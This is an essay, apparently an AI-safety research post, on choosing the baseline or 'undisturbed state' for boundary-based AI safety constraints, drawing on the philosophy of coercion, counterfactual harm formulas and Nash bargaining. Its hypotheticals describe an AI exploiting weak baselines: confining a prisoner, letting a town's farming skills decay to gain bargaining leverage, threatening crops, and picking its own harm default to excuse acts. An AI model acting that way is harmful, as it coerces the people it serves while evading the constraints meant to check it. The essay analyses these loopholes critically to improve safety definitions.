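A reader of Lakin's posts advised people working on boundaries to study the philosophy of the 1970s rather than reinvent it, and davidad has said that his phrase "night watchman" comes from Nozick's. Nozick had encountered the problem of the undisturbed state in his article "Coercion" (1969), before he wrote *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*.

He asked what makes a proposal a threat. Threats and ordinary offers both have the form "I will bring about this consequence if and only if you do that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that a robber and a drug company could both propose "your money or your life". The robber is making a threat because, if refused, he would leave his victim worse off than the victim would otherwise have been, whereas the company would leave the patient as it found him. Telling them apart requires a baseline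 for the person who receives the proposal. An AI that sells a dying man his cure is in the company's position, at least if the man's undisturbed state includes the disease.

Nozick's baseline was the "normal or natural or expected course of events", a phrase he showed to be ambiguous with an example. A slave owner beats a man every morning, whatever the man does. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the man carries out some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the man could avoid a beating he would otherwise receive. It is a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating him at all. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* calls these the statistical and the moral baseline.

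The prisoner's case has the same structure. davidad's verdict on the concrete depends on a statistical baseline, what a model predicts for her, and years of confinement have lowered it. Her boundary would therefore protect her less the longer somebody had been violating it. On a moral baseline, the earlier confinement makes no difference, and an AI that helps to hold her is violating her boundary.

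Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two diverge. The slave would prefer not to be beaten every morning, so the owner is threatening him. The prisoner would also choose the moral baseline.

This gives good answers in both cases, but it relies on preferences, and Critch wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. It is also hard to limit the role of preferences. The philosopher Michael Gorr argued that if they matter when the baselines diverge, they should matter when the baselines agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so a company that proposed to cut off those who didn't pay would count as coercing them. Similarly, the dying man would prefer a world in which the AI gave him the cure, and his neighbour might prefer one in which it gave her a yacht.

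Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is too unstable to serve as a baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a university course handout, explains his point with a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. An AI that raised the price of the town's food could likewise claim that it had only made a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative is a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out what the person making the proposal contributes. This resembles asking how the town would be without the AI, and the answer depends on how much of the AI's involvement is subtracted. The residents would starve without today's deliveries, but they would still be farming if the AI had been absent for the whole thirty years.

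In David Zimmerman's island example, an employer offers a destitute person stuck on an island work for barely enough to live on. The employer has also been stopping anyone from building a boat. The wage improves her present situation, but Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because he compares it with what she would have had without that interference, perhaps a better job on the mainland.

Under Zimmerman's baseline, an AI that sabotaged the town's tractors and then offered food in exchange for obedience would be coercing the residents. An AI that let them forget how to farm before making the same offer wouldn't obviously be coercing them, since it never stopped them from learning. Zimmerman calls an offer exploitative rather than coercive when the person making it didn't cause the need.

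Alan Wertheimer's influential account of coercion uses a moral baseline throughout. A proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, usually because it would violate his rights. It coerces him only if he also has no reasonable choice but to give in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepts that several baselines are useful and that the right one depends on what is at issue. A judge can choose a baseline for each case, but the designers of a safety constraint have to choose one before they know the cases.

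Kiener reports that critics of moral baselines say they make the idea of coercion redundant, are circular and explain things in the wrong order. The critics also point out that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is plainly coercing someone, even if the order is legitimate.

The charge of circularity applies directly to boundaries. If a violation is whatever leaves a person worse off than they are entitled to be, and they are entitled to an unviolated boundary, then the definition of a violation depends on itself. Nozick's theory of rights doesn't easily solve this problem. On the reading in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, someone infringes a right by crossing the boundaries it protects without suitable authorization, so we need to know a person's rights before we know which of their boundaries count. Law could break the circle by listing what people are entitled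 to, but the slave owner's law entitled the man he beat to almost nothing.

Some philosophers have tried to define coercion without a baseline. Joel Feinberg measured how much pressure a proposal puts on someone's will, so by his account the threat of a pat on the back could coerce a person who has a dire fear of them. Scott Anderson looks instead at whether the coercer uses force, violence or a similar power to constrain or disable somebody. Anderson's approach handles the prisoner well, because the AI that pours the concrete is using such a power against her, however long she has been inside. It helps less with the town, where the AI uses no force and stops work.

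### Harm and the default action

The dying man's case turns on whether the AI harms him or merely fails to benefit him. The most widely accepted definition of harm, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, holds that an act harms a person overall if and only if they would have been better off had nobody performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula an AI could use. In a situation $x$, an agent takes action $a$ and the outcome is $y$. The harm is

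$$h(a,x,y) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; U(\bar a, x, Y_{\bar a}) - U(a,x,y)\big)\,\Big|\, a,x,y\Big],$$

where $U$ is how well off the affected person is, $\bar a$ is a default action, and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced. The expectation is needed because nobody can observe that outcome, only estimate it from a causal model. The agent then maximizes $U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is its aversion to harm. This closely resembles a truncated impact penalty, with one person's welfare in place of the state of the world and the default action as its baseline.

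Richens and colleagues illustrate the idea with a disease that kills half of those who have it. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients recover, so an agent that looks only at outcomes can't choose between them. But the first treatment never kills anyone, while the second kills 20 of every 100 patients, 10 of whom would have recovered without it. If the default action is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second.

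They also applied the formula to aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia. A statistical model fitted to pooled data from randomized trials predicts how much a given dose reduces a patient's symptoms. The default was a zero dose. Responses vary, so some patients would have done better without the drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. When the researchers set $\lambda$ to 100, so that a unit of harm counted 101 times as much as a unit of benefit, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose with an average effect 0.2% below the maximum halved the expected harm, and one with an average effect 2% below the maximum reduced it by 90%.

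These ratios are impressive for a small change in dose. But the model includes only symptoms, so it omits side effects that leave symptoms unchanged. The default was also unusually easy to choose, because drug trials already compare patients with others who don't receive the drug.

Another of their examples applies to people who make their own choices. Alice has invested $80 and will get back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can make a trade that adds a certain $10 to her return, scale the investment up or down, or cancel it and return her $80. An assistant averse to variance never makes the trade, because it doesn't reduce the variance. Instead, the assistant shrinks her investment and may cancel it. It treats the market's fluctuations as if it had caused them, much as an agent with the starting-state baseline treats the diner's meal. An assistant averse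 to causing harm never reduces her expected return, because its default is to leave Alice's investment as she made it.

Richens and colleagues prove a general result behind this example. If an agent's objective depends only on what happens, and not on what would have happened otherwise, then under fairly weak conditions there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which the agent will do needless harm, even if it retrains in the changed environment. This is a strong argument for using baselines, but the theorem already defines harm as a loss compared with the default action, so it won't persuade someone who doubts that a violation is a comparison at all.

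The formula doesn't specify the default action. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but she hasn't harmed him, because the obvious default is that she gives him nothing. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the obvious default is that she hands them over, so she harms him by keeping them. Similarly, a bystander who doesn't treat a dying patient fails to benefit him, while a doctor who ignores the guidelines and doesn't treat him does harm, even though the patient dies of the same disease in both cases.

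Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for choosing the default. They treat it as part of the question, so whoever asks about harm has to specify it, just as a medical researcher has to specify what a treatment is compared with. They consider this freedom a strength of their definition. It is a strength when a researcher chooses the default, but an AI that could choose its own could excuse almost anything it did.

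Specifying a default action doesn't always settle whether someone was harmed. Suppose a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing $2. In another case, someone who can't rescue Bob from a torturer shoots him to give him a painless death. The two cases have the same causal model apart from the labels, yet most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and that the shooter, all things considered, didn't. Richens and colleagues get both answers by ignoring the first thief's effect on the second thief but including the shooter's effect on the torturer. Someone has to choose which causal paths to include, and here the choice depends on the moral judgement it is supposed to explain.

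A rival account replaces the default action with a default level of welfare. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, count an act as harmful if it causes a person to end up below that level when an alternative would have left them better off. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter if the default is to receive one, but only fails to benefit him if the default is no tip. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people can disagree about the right level, for instance in cases of euthanasia.

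A fixed level, close to what the person is entitled to or to typical functioning, would allow an AI to take anything the person had above it. Richens and colleagues raise a related difficulty. Bob has $1, a hacker steals some of his money, and a kind colleague replaces it. If the default is $1, Bob does not end up below it, so the theft counts as harmless.

*Quantifying Harm* (2022), which continues the rival account, also compares an act with every alternative open to the agent instead of with one default action. Richens and colleagues reply that this comparison makes even the treatment that never kills anyone harmful, because some patients who die after it would have lived with the other treatment. For an AI with many abilities, the comparison would make almost every act harmful to somebody, unless the default level of welfare was low enough to excuse the act.

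### Boundaries as the default

In the comments on *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, Lakin quotes the admission that no general method exists for choosing the default action, and suggests that boundaries could provide one. He starts from the premise that it is unworkable to rely on forcing people to do what they haven't agreed to. In his account, only Bob can do certain things and Alice can't meddle in them, so all she can do is mind her own business. Lakin calls this individual sovereignty and treats it as the default, to which people then add a limited number of agreements, each with a limited scope.

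Lakin's test case is somebody having a heart attack. A mule farmer who fails to save them has done no harm, because nobody expects a farmer to treat heart attacks, but a doctor who doesn't try has done harm. Lakin says the farmer is minding his own business, while the doctor has contracted to treat patients who pay. Some countries also have laws that oblige people to rescue strangers, and Lakin thinks residents "agree" to these laws by living there.

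This resembles Nozick's order of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that, for Nozick, rights come before any social contract and limit what people and governments may do. Lakin wants to replace these rights with something an observer could detect, and would formalize it with Markov blankets.

His proposal handles the four cases well. The woman may leave her church because her beliefs are her own affair. The AI may not pour concrete around the prisoner, because holding her in is not minding its own business. Whether the AI may stop farming or keep the cure depends on what it has agreed to.

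To avoid circularity, though, the default has to come from facts about boundaries, not from prior judgements about who may do what. Lakin supports it by saying that people can't control one another's actions or observe one another's experience. This is roughly true of Alice and Bob, but it may not be true of Bob and a powerful AI, which is the relationship the rule has to govern. If the AI could control Bob, "can't" would have to mean "mustn't", and the default would be a moral rule that needed justification on other grounds.

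The same question arises for the agreements, because an agreement counts only if nobody coerced the people who made it. The prisoner might sign a contract that let the AI pour the concrete in return for better meals. Whether she was free to refuse depends on whether the meals were an offer or a threat, and that depends on her baseline. If the baseline is her own sovereignty, she should never have been in the cell and the contract is void, but if it is her present situation, the contract is a good deal. Lakin would surely pick the first, but a Markov blanket around her body doesn't determine which baseline is right.

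Treating residence as agreement makes this worse. If living in a country means agreeing to its laws, then living in a city run by an AI presumably means agreeing to the AI's rules, including any that let it confine residents. One critic in the discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* anticipated a similar problem, arguing that if a boundary is wide enough to make its owner safe, others will have to cross it all the time. The framework then reduces to "implied consent", and the boundary no longer determines what is allowed.

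The proposal avoids circularity when the boundary is a person's skin, because a needle going through skin is a physical fact. An observer can tell that a stranger has injected someone without consulting a theory of rights, even if measuring the leak still requires a distribution over histories. Lakin's idea works for this narrow, bodily default, which might be enough for many uses. But it gives no clear answer about the concrete, the farms or the cure, because the AI never touches anybody's body in those cases. Widening the boundary to include a person's freedom of movement or food supply would settle them, but somebody would then have to decide how much freedom and food is theirs.

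### Fallback points in bargaining

Critch's original use for boundaries offers another way to fix the undisturbed state. In bargaining theory, two parties can produce something together and have to agree on how to share it. In the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed, they choose the division that maximizes

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what each party gets, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are what each would have if the talks failed. This pair of fallbacks is called the disagreement point. It provides a natural zero for each party's gains, which utility theory by itself doesn't, since adding a constant to somebody's utilities changes nothing about how they choose.

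The formula assumes that the fallbacks are fixed. Nash discussed this limitation three years after he proposed the formula. If a businessman threatens his counterpart during the talks, for example, the counterpart may call the police instead of going home, and the businessman's fallback becomes jail. Critch would look for a fixed fallback by asking what protections exist before the parties start to talk.

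In the farming town, the residents' share of the food depends on their fallback, which is what they would have if talks with the AI failed. Suppose the residents could grow food worth 60 alone, the AI's fallback is 0, and together they can produce 100. Cooperation adds 40, which they split equally, so the residents get 80 and the AI gets 20. If the AI can threaten to blight the fields when talks fail, the residents' fallback drops to 0 and they get only 50. A boundary around the fields that the AI can't cross keeps their fallback at 60 and their share at 80.

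Thirty years later, nobody in the town can farm. The residents' fallback is 0 again and their share is back to 50, although the AI has never entered a field without permission. A boundary prevents attacks on a fallback but doesn't keep it from being lost through neglect. An AI that bargains in this way gains 30 when the town's farming skills disappear, so it would have good reason to supply the town generously during those thirty years.

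This idea doesn't give a suitable undisturbed state for a prisoner or a slave. Critch asks what protections already exist, and they have none. The prisoner's fallback, or disagreement point, is her cell, so an AI could give her a slightly larger cell in return for a lifetime of work, and both would be better off than at that fallback. One could ask instead what protections ought to exist, but that is a question about entitlement, and the fallback was supposed to help answer it.

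There is also a less obvious circularity in the protections themselves. Critch's examples include the customs of minding one's own business and letting people do as they like at home. Communities presumably arrived at many such customs through something like bargaining, and national borders often come from treaties. If a bargain needs a fallback, and a fallback needs a boundary, then a boundary that came from a bargain depends on an earlier boundary.

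A reader of Critch's first post on boundaries described how such a regress might go. When talks fail, the parties escalate, then bargain again from behind tighter and less comfortable boundaries. A country might fall back from its border to its cities, and a person from their property to their home and then to their body. The regress therefore needn't be endless, because it stops at whatever a party can hold without anyone else's agreement. Two people of similar strength can each hold quite a lot, which may be why the arrangement works between neighbours. Against an AI that can get through any barrier and persuade anyone, people might be unable to hold anything, and the undisturbed state would then be whatever the AI chose to leave them.
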